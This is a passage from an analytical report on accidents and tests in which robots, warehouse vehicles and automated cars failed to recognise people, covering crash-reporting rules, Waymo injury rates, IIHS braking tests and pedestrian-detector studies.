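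State investigators reconstructed the accident in eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018). They believe that a strip of plastic wrapping had stuck to the vehicle's raised forks and hung in the area that the sensors covered. To pull it out, the worker probably bent or knelt under the forks, where the sensors could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the sensors detected no obstacle, so the vehicle resumed its task and lowered the forks, crushing him against a wheel cover. A colleague who came to investigate a noise saw him slumped over the vehicle, but it began to move again before the colleague could reach the emergency stop.

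The investigators called their findings preliminary, and the colleague saw only the aftermath. If the findings are right, the vehicle never sensed the man (type 1). Its label-independent detection did detect the plastic, and would presumably have detected him if he had been in front of the sensors. The fault was in the rule for restarting, which treated the removal of one obstacle as proof that nobody was in danger. But when an obstacle has just disappeared, that is good evidence that a person is nearby, because somebody probably removed it.

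The Cruise car in San Francisco moved in a similar way when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. Both machines had stopped, then moved again relying on sensors that could not show where the person was. A conservative default would not have prevented the Washington death either, because by then the sensors no longer detected any object.

In its manual, the manufacturer instructed workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle. The vehicle would then have needed a manual reset, but it did not require workers to take this step. Other employees said strips of plastic often set off the alarms, so workers had many chances to skip the step without being hurt. These false alarms repeatedly drew people towards the forks, which is a different problem from the sudden braking that worries designers of self-driving cars.

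The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks. These might help, but safety would still depend on people remembering the same precaution every time. A vehicle that always waited for a manual reset would not depend on memory, although each strip of plastic would hold up work for longer.

In *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues describe this case and two injuries from demolition robots, which workers steer by remote control. In one, the operator was moving a power cable when the controller on his waist bumped against the machine, which moved and pinned him to a wall. In the other, a stabilising leg lifted off the ground as the operator pressed down with the machine's breaker, then came down on his foot. Neither accident involved a decision by software about what was nearby. One proposed remedy is a warning system based on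 radio tags. The system can detect a nearby tag wearer without recognising a human shape, but it doesn't protect anyone who isn't wearing a tag.

### Robots among the public

In shops and on pavements, robots are not fenced off from people, and passers-by cannot be trained to work around them. In July 2016 a security robot made by Knightscope collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. His parents said that it knocked him down and ran over his foot without stopping. Knightscope said that the robot had veered to avoid him, that he had run backwards into it, and that it had then stopped. The boy had minor injuries.

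By Knightscope's account, the robot detected the child and either predicted the wrong path for him (type 3) or could not get out of his way in time (type 4). By his parents' account, it may never have sensed him, or may have lost track of him once he was on the floor. The company also said that the robot had registered no vibration alert and no motor fault of the kind an obstacle would cause. This is weak evidence that it did not run over his foot, because a heavy machine might roll over something so small without triggering either. The two sides disagree about whether the robot detected him and stopped, but neither claimed that it mistook him for something else.

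A robot can also endanger someone by standing still. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a Starship delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get out of the road. The traffic lights changed while she was still in the road. The university suspended its trial of the robots. It is unclear from her report what the robot's sensors had registered. But even if the robot had identified her as a person, it might have stayed where it was if it was programmed to stop and wait for people. To avoid blocking her way, it would have needed to recognise the ramp as a place to keep clear.

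### Whether the machines had a category for people

The table covers the accidents for which there is at least a plausible account of why the machine moved.

| Accident | What started the movement | What the machine registered | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2002 | Unknown, possibly a sensor test | Unknown | Probably no category for people (5) |
| Western Australia, reported 2013 | Worker activated a light sensor | Apparently a load to pick up | No category for people (5) |
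| Washington State, 2015 | Worker removed an obstacle | A clear path | Never sensed (1) |
| Palo Alto, 2016 | Robot was on patrol | Disputed | Wrong path (3) or late response (4), on the company's account |
| Goseong, 2023 | Probably a box in the man's hands | A box | No category for people (5) |
| Goseong, 2026 | Colleague pressed reset | A command to restart | Probably no category for people (5) |

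The factory cases support the claim that most of these machines could not mislabel people because they had no category for them. None of the four accidents with fixed factory robots provides good evidence that software detected a person and chose the wrong label, and only the 2023 death in Goseong was reported that way. The laser-guided vehicle is a partial exception because its designers intended it to detect workers, though apparently only as obstacles.

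The claim is less certain than the table suggests. In two of the factory cases, nobody described the robot's sensors in detail, so its lack of a category for people is inferred from how it behaved. The sample also includes only accidents that somebody wrote up, and it is weighted heavily towards palletising robots, which do a simple job. It provides little evidence about newer warehouse robots that use cameras to label what is around them. Those robots do have a category for people, so they could apply it wrongly.

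Official injury records do little to fill the gap. Schoonover and colleagues point out that the United States had no standard code for injuries involving robots, and that its injury data lacked detail on how they happened. A keyword search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, the federal accident database, returns some unrelated cases, including an employee who died of natural causes. It also returns one-line descriptions such as "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm", which don't show what the robot had sensed.

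## Counts and rates of harm

No US agency counts how many people machines injure because the software did not recognise them. Calculating a rate would also require a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or hours people spend near a robot, which few companies publish. Waymo publishes its crashes and driverless mileage. Those figures put its fleet's rate of reported injuries to unrecognised pedestrians at no more than about one per 39 million miles, and the real rate could be far lower.

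### What companies must report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and driver assistance. The current rules, in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and apply to crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. Companies have five days to report such a crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed, and many lesser crashes that damage property.

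These rules should capture almost every case in which an automated vehicle hits and injures a pedestrian, but they do not capture near misses. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way, the company does not have to report it. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies.

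The reports also lack a field for what the software perceived. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), a guide to the form that companies used until June 2025, defines 137 fields, including the weather, the lighting, the speed limit and which parts of the vehicle made contact. One field gives the type of object or road user that the vehicle actually hit, with "pedestrian" among the options, but not how the software classified it. NHTSA has since shortened the form by removing items it did not consider critical to safety.

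That leaves the narrative, a free-text account of up to 4,000 characters that the company writes. The company may mention a perception failure there, but it can claim that parts of the narrative are confidential, and NHTSA then blacks them out in the public version.

NHTSA built the system to give early warning of defects, and a short report may be enough for that purpose because the agency can demand more data once it opens an investigation. The database gives only the number of people hit, not how often software fails to recognise people.

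### Seven crashes in 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had been in seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, whoever was at fault. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas.

Seven crashes in 271.3 million miles is one per 38.8 million. Because seven is a small number, luck could have moved it a good deal in either direction. Waymo allows for this with an exact Poisson interval, which assumes that crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate. The method looks for the lowest and highest averages that are still reasonably compatible with seven crashes:

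- If the true average were 2.81 crashes per 271.3 million miles, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seen totals of seven or more.
- If it were 14.42, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seven or fewer.

Dividing the mileage by these two averages gives a 95% interval from one crash per 96 million miles to one per 19 million. The table shows the same calculation for Waymo's counts for cyclists and motorcyclists, whom software can also fail to recognise.

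| Person injured | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Miles per Waymo crash (millions) | 95% interval (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 39 | 19 to 96 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 30 | 16 to 66 |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 34 | 17 to 79 |
| All three | 24 | 201 | 11 | 8 to 18 |

The count of seven pedestrian crashes covers all causes. Any crash in which Waymo's software failed to recognise a pedestrian and the car then hit and injured them should be among the seven, so there were at most seven such cases and possibly none. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate of such crashes is probably below one per 19 million miles.

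This ceiling is probably well above the true figure, because a pedestrian crash can happen without any error by the car. Researchers at the IIHS examined six pedestrian crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles, each serious enough that someone might have called the police. The automated vehicle hit the pedestrian in only two of them. In others, a pedestrian may have walked into the vehicle, or another vehicle may have hit the pedestrian.

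The ceiling also applies only to injuries, not to how often the software misses people, since most misses probably end without contact. If one miss in a thousand led to an injury, seven injuries would imply 7,000 misses. Nobody outside the company knows the real ratio. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so the seven would not include a pedestrian whom another driver hit while swerving to avoid a Waymo.

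### Sorting the crashes by type of failure

Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash in its analysis, so anyone can look up the matching narratives. It is harder to tell from a narrative which step failed.

The crash that injured a nine-year-old in Santa Monica is very probably one of the seven, since the car was driverless, the street was in one of Waymo's service areas and the girl reported minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) identifies the crash as report 30270-13850. According to the report's narrative, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, an SUV hid the girl and the car braked hard, which fits a late response (type 4). But the narrative does not state when the software detected her or how it labelled her, and the car would also have braked hard if it had labelled her wrongly. The case for type 4 rests mainly on Waymo's separate public statement about when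 its system detected her. If that statement is right, at most six of the seven pedestrians went unrecognised, a rate of at most one per 45 million miles.

The Santa Monica case is relatively easy to classify because the narrative includes both an obstruction and braking. If a narrative included neither, the car might have failed to sense the person (type 1), mislabelled them (type 2) or lost track of them (type 3). Such a narrative could also describe a pedestrian who walked into the side of a stationary car. Type 5, a machine with no category for people, does not apply here because Waymo's software has one.

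Narratives are more useful for judging who ran into whom. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed reports of 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. The main pattern was human drivers running into Waymos, and Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier period. Both articles rely on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes. The other driver or a police report could contradict a false account of who hit whom, but no bystander can see what label the software assigned.

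### The IIHS study

The IIHS, which US insurers fund, did its own comparison of self-driving vehicles with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records, many of them duplicates, covered 977 separate incidents. About a quarter of these happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes (in some, a parking barrier came down on the car).

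Companies have reported scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. To make the comparison fair, the three researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the remaining 736 incidents. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to the 82% Waymo calculates from its own, more recent data.

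The judgements were subjective, but the researchers made some effort to check them. Police involvement appeared in 68% of the reports they coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". They also counted every "maybe" against Waymo.

The study provides much weaker evidence about pedestrians. Waymo vehicles had one crash with a pedestrian, while human drivers would have had about four over the same distance. The 95% interval runs from 97% fewer crashes than human drivers to 69% more, so this result alone could easily be due to chance. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists and human drivers would have had between two and three, which is no sign of an advantage. The study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but at the human rate there would have been only about one.

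Other companies' vehicles appear in the crash reports but not in the comparison. Cruise, for instance, had 41 driverless crashes that someone might have reported to the police, including two with pedestrians. Without Cruise's mileage, the researchers could not tell whether that number was high for the distance driven. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage and other companies do not.

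Teoh and colleagues criticize the federal data for vague phrases such as "sustained minor damage" and for redactions, which affected nearly every narrative and removed some completely. They consider their own method, in which three people read every narrative, unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, mark one definitive record for each crash and use the same injury scale as police reports. These changes would make crash rates much easier to calculate, but they would not show what the software had perceived.

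NHTSA had already turned down several such requests in its May notice. The agency said the order was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that collecting mileage would change its focus. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may reopen the question.

### How far to trust the comparison with human drivers

Waymo's claim of 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes compares its count of seven with the 93 it estimates human drivers would have had. The estimate is less certain than the count. It equals 0.34 crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 0.08.

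Part of the gap exists because Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense areas with more crashes. The IIHS used whole urban areas, so its San Francisco figure includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo also adds an allowance for injuries not reported to the police, based on a national estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this allowance, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63.

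Waymo's approach is reasonable, because a robotaxi that spends its day in central San Francisco should be compared with people who drive there, and Waymo's count includes minor injuries that might never be reported to the police. But the conclusion holds even at the lower IIHS rate, at which human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo had seven, which is 69% fewer, with a 95% interval of 37% to 88%. This calculation is rough because the IIHS data cover earlier years and leave out Atlanta, but most of the mismatches bias the comparison against Waymo.

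The result has also been stable. Waymo's figure for pedestrian injury crashes was 92% below the human estimate at 96 million miles and, according to Waymo (2026), 93% below it at 220 million. These totals overlap, so the figures do not independently confirm each other. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, finds the consistency between cities reassuring.

The figures come from a narrow range of driving. Almost 90% of the miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data don't record it. Both benchmarks count miles, not encounters with pedestrians, so they cannot show how well a car performs when someone steps into the road.

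An automated car could be worse than an attentive driver at recognising people and still injure fewer of them, because human drivers also hit pedestrians when they are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. The earlier IIHS analysis of police-reported crashes attributed 23% to errors of sensing and perceiving alone. If the same share applied to pedestrian crashes, which is a large assumption, such errors would account for about 21 of the 93 crashes in Waymo's estimate, but only about five of the 23 at the lower IIHS rate. Waymo's ceiling of seven is well below 21 but slightly above five. The data therefore support the claim that Waymo injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but they do not show whether it is better at recognising them.

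### Deaths and injuries from robots at work

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) provides the main national count of work deaths involving robots. Layne searched the descriptions in the government's census of fatal workplace injuries for keywords and found 41 deaths in 26 years, or between one and two a year. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths. In 78%, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of those workers were maintaining a robot at the time.

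The best source on injuries that people survive is OSHA's database of severe injuries. Employers must report an injury if a worker is admitted to hospital or loses an eye or part of a limb. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in the database between 2015 and 2022, with 93 injuries. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, typically amputating fingers or fracturing the head or torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots, which mostly broke people's legs and feet. The database omits states that run their own workplace safety programmes, such as California and Washington, so the national total must be higher.

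Unlike Waymo's counts, these cannot serve as an upper limit, because a keyword search finds a death only if someone described the machine as a robot, and an official might have written "palletiser" or "conveyor" instead. The search results are also a poor guide to how well robots perceive people, since most of the deaths involved stationary robots, and many such robots have no category for people at all (type 5).

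Calculating a meaningful rate of harm would require the number of hours that people spend within a robot's reach, preferably recorded separately for maintenance and normal operation, but no national survey collects this. Deaths per robot would be a poor substitute, because a robot that works alone behind a fence endangers nobody until someone goes in. Maintenance may be prominent in Layne's data because it is especially dangerous, or simply because it is when most people get close to a robot. Accident investigations favour the first explanation, since they describe workers inside fences with the power on, but the counts alone are not enough to tell which is right.

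### Machines without a usable rate

NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports a year of crashes involving driver assistance, but it does not collect the number of miles people drive with these systems switched on, so the reports alone cannot give a crash rate. The count is also uneven, because some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may learn of a crash only from a complaint or a news story. NHTSA also says that companies have sometimes reported driver assistance as automated driving, and the reverse. Even with perfect data, a crash rate would measure the software and its supervising driver together. If the software misses a pedestrian and the driver brakes in time to prevent a crash, the reports do not include the software's error.

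NHTSA's order covers vehicles made primarily for public roads. That includes the road-going delivery vehicles of Nuro, which the order names, but probably not small delivery robots that travel mostly on the pavement. If one of these robots knocks someone over, its operator may have no duty to tell NHTSA, and an injured passer-by would not appear in workplace records either.

Humanoid robots are not motor vehicles, so the order does not apply to them. A severe enough factory injury could be reported to OSHA, but the report would have no standard code to distinguish a humanoid from any other machine. A low injury count would also be weak evidence of safety while few of these robots work close to people. By the same Poisson method, a fleet with no injuries in 10,000 hours of close contact could still have a true rate of one injury per 3,300 hours, or about one every 20 months for someone working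 beside a robot full time.

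## Controlled tests of whether machines see people

Crash counts depend on which people a fleet's vehicles happen to encounter. In a controlled test, engineers choose the dummy and its clothing, the car's speed and the lighting, then change one of them and repeat the run. Unlike crash counts, these tests can show that a car hits a dummy in one outfit but stops for the same dummy in another.

Most cars in track tests are ordinary ones with automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. These systems are much simpler than a robotaxi's, so their failures do not show how a Waymo would perform.

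### Braking for a dummy

IIHS's *Front crash prevention* describes the three scenarios in which the institute rates pedestrian braking. In daylight, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked vehicles as the car approaches at 12 or 25 mph. The other two scenarios take place in the dark with an adult dummy, which either walks across the road in front of a car travelling at the same speeds or stands near the edge of the lane with its back to a car approaching at 25 or 37 mph. A motor swings the legs of the crossing dummies to imitate walking. Testers make three runs at each speed and award points for the average reduction in speed, so a car can score points and still hit the dummy.

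When the IIHS introduced night tests of pedestrian braking in August 2022, four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating and more than half earned a basic score or no credit, according to *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022). The same weakness had already appeared in real crashes. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars with pedestrian braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that the difference disappeared at night on roads without streetlights. The two findings agree only roughly, but they are some evidence that track results carry over to the street.

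In 2019, pedestrian braking prevented none of the night-time collisions in tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation. In newer cars tested in 2025, it prevented 60%, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. Carscoops adds that AAA tested four cars and that one, a 2025 Toyota Camry, avoided every collision at night. If all four made the same number of runs, the other three avoided about 47% on average. AASHTO Journal infers that the technology is significantly reducing night-time crashes, but track tests of four cars cannot establish that. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) emphasises the remaining failures.

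Work vehicles also vary widely in performance by manufacturer. In October, IIHS (2026) published its first crash-avoidance ratings for cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups. Marginal and poor ratings were common, but two electric delivery vans, the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 and the Rivian RCV-Delivery 500, earned good ratings for avoiding pedestrians.

### The reflective clothing experiment

Road workers wear reflective strips so that drivers will notice them. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (January 2025) describes an experiment on whether emergency braking systems also detect people wearing the strips. Researchers drove three 2023 vehicle models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the track in the dark. They dressed it in black, in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a reflective jacket with black trousers, or in white.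 They lit the crosswalk at 10 lux, at 20 lux (the level federal guidance recommends), or not at all.

The table gives the average reduction in speed with low-beam headlights. A figure of 100% means the car stopped in every run, and 0% means it never slowed.

| Car | Added lighting | Black | Black with reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
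| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%, while the Subaru hit it once. The researchers tried high beams only with black clothing on an unlit road, where they raised the Honda's average speed reduction from nothing to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

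The strips made the Mazda's response worse. At 20 lux it slowed by 84% for the dummy in black, but it did not slow at all when the researchers added strips to the same clothes. Darkness alone cannot explain this failure, because the car's sensors could evidently detect the dummy without the strips.

IIHS does not know the cause. David Kidd, the study's author, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors. The problem may start with the strips' material, which reflects light back towards its source instead of scattering it. A camera behind the windscreen is close enough to the headlights to record the strips as very bright, while the black cloth between them stays dark. A driver sees the strips swing together and recognises someone walking. Software that learned to recognise people from ordinary pictures relies on a connected outline, with a head, a trunk and legs, and may detect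 only separate bars.

The results for the reflective jacket partly support this idea. A jacket makes one large bright patch instead of several small ones, and on the darker roads the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for plain black clothing. That suggests the broken pattern was more of a problem than the brightness. But the Honda never slowed for the jacket either, so the two systems may have failed for different reasons.

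Clothing makes little difference to radar. Cars that combine radar with a camera often brake hard for a pedestrian only if the camera also identifies one, because radar alone produces too many false alarms. If the Honda and Mazda work this way, their radar could have detected the dummy without triggering hard braking because the camera didn't identify it as a pedestrian. Subaru's system uses a pair of cameras, which can measure the distance to a solid object without first identifying it. This may be why the Forester did so well, but the three cars differ in too many ways for the experiment to show it.

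The researchers measured only the cars' speed. When a car did not slow, it may never have sensed the dummy (type 1), mislabelled it (type 2) or recognised it too late (type 4). The averages also don't show how the runs varied. A 39% reduction could mean moderate braking every time, or a full stop in some runs and no braking in others. Some odd results, such as the Honda doing worse with white clothing in brighter light, may be due to chance. The results for the strips are much firmer, because neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at any of the three light levels. AAA later found something similar with other cars. AASHTO Journal reports that the high-visibility clothing roadside assistance crews wear sometimes improved braking and sometimes prevented detection completely.

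Before this experiment, the Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in the IIHS night test. The dummy in that test wore a black shirt and blue trousers. The rating was accurate for that dummy but a poor guide to how the car would respond to a road worker.

### The US braking rule

In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which will eventually require every new car in the United States to pass a pedestrian braking test. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year across pedestrian crashes and crashes between vehicles. To pass, a car must not touch the dummy, whereas the IIHS gives credit for slowing down. The test conditions come from *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of the federal regulations.

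| Scenario | Car's speed (km/h) | Dummy's speed (km/h) | Lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crosses from the right, to the edge of the car's path | 10 to 60 | 5 | Daylight |
| Adult crosses from the right, to the middle of the car's path | 10 to 60 | 5 | Daylight and dark |
| Adult crosses from the left | 10 to 60 | 8 | Daylight |
| Child crosses from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 | 5 | Daylight |
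| Adult stands in the lane, facing away | 10 to 55 | 0 | Daylight and dark |
| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 10 to 65 | 5 | Daylight and dark |

The top speed in the table, 65 km/h, is about 40 mph. "Dark" means no more than 0.2 lux, a hundredth of the brightest crosswalk lighting in the IIHS experiment, and testers must run the dark scenarios once with low beams and once with high beams. The rule is demanding about darkness, but its other conditions are easy. The road is dry, the sensors are clean, there is no rain or fog, and the car does not drive towards a low sun. A car could pass every test in NHTSA's braking rule and still fail in glare, fog and dust, the conditions of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating.

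The child scenario resembles the Santa Monica crash, in which a girl came out between stopped vehicles. The parked cars may stand as little as 2.2 metres from the centre of the approaching car's path. At 5 km/h, a brisk adult walk, the child covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 22 metres. At the braking rate police measured in Tempe, the car needs 11 of those metres to stop, which leaves about 0.8 seconds to detect the child and build brake pressure. If the child ran at 10 km/h, she would come into view only 11 metres ahead, leaving no time to react. Passing this test shows only that a car can react to a walking child in daylight.

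The rule also limits false alarms. The car must not brake noticeably in two daytime tests at 80 km/h. In one it drives over a steel plate lying on the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. Nothing in these tests looks like a person, so a system that brakes whenever it mistakes a coat on a railing for a person could still pass. Passing therefore shows little about how a manufacturer has balanced missed people against false alarms.

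Manufacturers objected to the rule from the start. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider in June 2024 and got only small changes. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month at the government's request. The case was still on hold in April 2026.

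On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving large manufacturers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. Although the announcement is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the extension is not final. The public can still comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule. NHTSA's reason is that cars from the 2025 model year do not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the proposal "an unnecessary delay". NHTSA has also postponed pedestrian braking tests in its consumer ratings by a year, to the 2027 model year (NHTSA, 2025).

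NHTSA tested pedestrian automatic emergency braking on five cars in 2023. One passed every test and the other four failed at least two scenarios each, according to Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report*. The car that passed was the smallest and lightest, so shorter braking distances may have helped it. Teledyne FLIR also commissioned tests of several 2024 models. All of them passed by day, but only a car fitted with a thermal camera passed every test at night. Teledyne FLIR makes thermal cameras and so has an obvious interest in that result, but it is consistent with the night-time weakness that the IIHS and AAA found independently.

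### What the dummies leave out

Every dummy in the federal and IIHS tests is an upright adult or child, and none uses a wheelchair or carries anything large. The woman who died in Tempe was pushing a bicycle, and the woman in San Francisco was lying in the road when the Cruise car reached her. A car could pass all of these tests without being able to recognise either woman. Two systems that sometimes stopped for a dummy in plain black failed to stop when the same dummy wore a few reflective strips, so success with a standing figure is weak evidence that a car will recognise someone whose whole outline is different.

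Manufacturers also know the dummy, its clothes and its route in advance, so they can tune their software to the test. If they do, a car's score may improve more than its safety. A test with an unannounced outfit or posture would be harder to prepare for.

Some features of the tests instead make cars look worse than they are. Nobody in the car brakes, whereas many real drivers would react to the warning. The dummy keeps walking into the car's path, while a real pedestrian may hurry or jump back. An ordinary dummy is also as cold as the track, so it lacks the body heat that makes a person stand out to a thermal camera. Teledyne FLIR recommends heated dummies for this reason.

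### Which people detectors miss

Researchers can use street photographs to test a detector on thousands of people, whereas a test track has room for only a few dummies. They mark every person in the pictures by hand, run the software and count how many of them it misses. If they also record each person's age or posture, they can compare how often the detector misses people in different groups.

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li et al., 2023) is the best-known comparison, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested eight research detectors on 8,311 images with about 20,000 age labels and 3,500 skin-tone labels. Detection accuracy was about 20% higher for adults than for children, and about 7.5% higher for people with lighter skin than for those with darker skin. A later version kept the age gap as its main result but gave skin tone less prominence. The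 age result was also better supported, because it was based on nearly six times as many labels.

A child is smaller than an adult and so fills fewer pixels at the same distance, which could account for much of the gap. A sharper camera would help with this. Children may also be scarcer in the pictures used to train detectors, a problem that adding more pictures of children would help correct. None of the eight detectors was a car company's own software, and all worked on single images without lidar or radar.

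Cruise's internal tests were closer to real driving. In November 2023, The Intercept published details from company documents about how Cruise's robotaxis dealt with children. In one safety assessment, Cruise used simulations to compare its cars with human drivers and concluded that it could not rule out that a driverless car might have hit a child. In a separate test drive, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with a wing mirror at 28 mph.

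The software detected the dummy in that test drive, which would have counted as a success in a study of photographs. But the car either predicted the wrong path for the dummy (type 3) or did not leave enough room (type 4), so a fairer detector would not have prevented the collision. A rule that made the car slow down and keep further away from small pedestrians might have prevented it, because children are more likely than adults to change direction suddenly.

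Detectors have changed a good deal since 2023. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested five more recent models, including YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using a stop sign as the target. Fog and a low sun reduced performance most, and it fell further when the sign was partly hidden or far away. A stop sign's fixed shape and colour make it easy to recognise, so weather that hides one is a reason to worry about whether the same camera would detect a person. The experiment cannot show whether these models still miss children more often than adults.

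### One image and a moving car

A detector in a car gets many chances to spot a pedestrian, unlike in a test on a single photograph. Suppose the detector examines ten images a second and misses a certain pedestrian in 20% of them at random. The chance that it misses five in a row is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000. Tracking software can fill shorter gaps by assuming the pedestrian keeps moving as before. If misses are random in this way, even a mediocre detector should almost never lose someone for half a second.

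The assumption that misses occur at random is weak. If a detector misses someone because of their clothing, it will probably miss them in the next image too. The Honda and Mazda had many chances to detect the dummy with reflective strips on each approach, but on average they did not slow at all. Darkness, fog and unusual postures also persist from one image to the next. A miss rate averaged over thousands of unrelated photographs does not distinguish a detector that occasionally misses each person from a far more dangerous one that always misses certain people.

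A single detection may not be enough either. Software commonly waits for several detections before it treats a new track as real, to avoid braking for brief noise. If detections are intermittent, the software may never confirm that anyone is there, or may keep restarting its estimate of their speed, as Uber's software did in Tempe for a different reason.

The timing of a miss matters as much as its length. On a dry road, a car at 25 mph needs about 13 metres to process what it senses and stop, a distance it would cover in a little over a second at that speed. If the software misses a pedestrian at 60 metres but detects them at 30, the car can still stop in time, but if it misses them from 15 metres to 5, the car will hit them.

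Vassilev and colleagues build this into their scoring. They calculate the distance a car needs to stop, and count perception as safe only if the detectors are confident about the stop sign while it is still further away than that. Stopping distance in metres is

*d* = *sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*)

where *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction, this gives 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. Rain therefore harms the car twice, because the sensors work less well just when they have to detect things at twice the distance.

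Volk and colleagues apply a similar idea to every object in a scene. Their method predicts where each object will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus a 10% margin. An undetected object counts as critical if the method predicts that it will come dangerously close to the car. For each critical miss, the method multiplies the perception system's score by a factor based on the likely injury: 0.9 if a collision would cause almost no injury, 0.5 if it would risk serious injury and zero if it would probably kill. One potentially fatal miss therefore reduces the score for the whole scene to zero. The researchers set these factors using their own judgement.

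### Which errors end in collisions

Nobody can blind a car on a public road to find out whether it hits someone. Researchers inject errors into simulated cars instead and count the crashes. Nascimento and colleagues, whose results for hidden and invented vehicles appear earlier, tried six kinds of error in all. Five of them clearly raised the odds of a collision:

- objects that disappeared from the list
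- a whole region in which the car detected nothing
- objects that did not exist
- positions that drifted in angle
- information that arrived late

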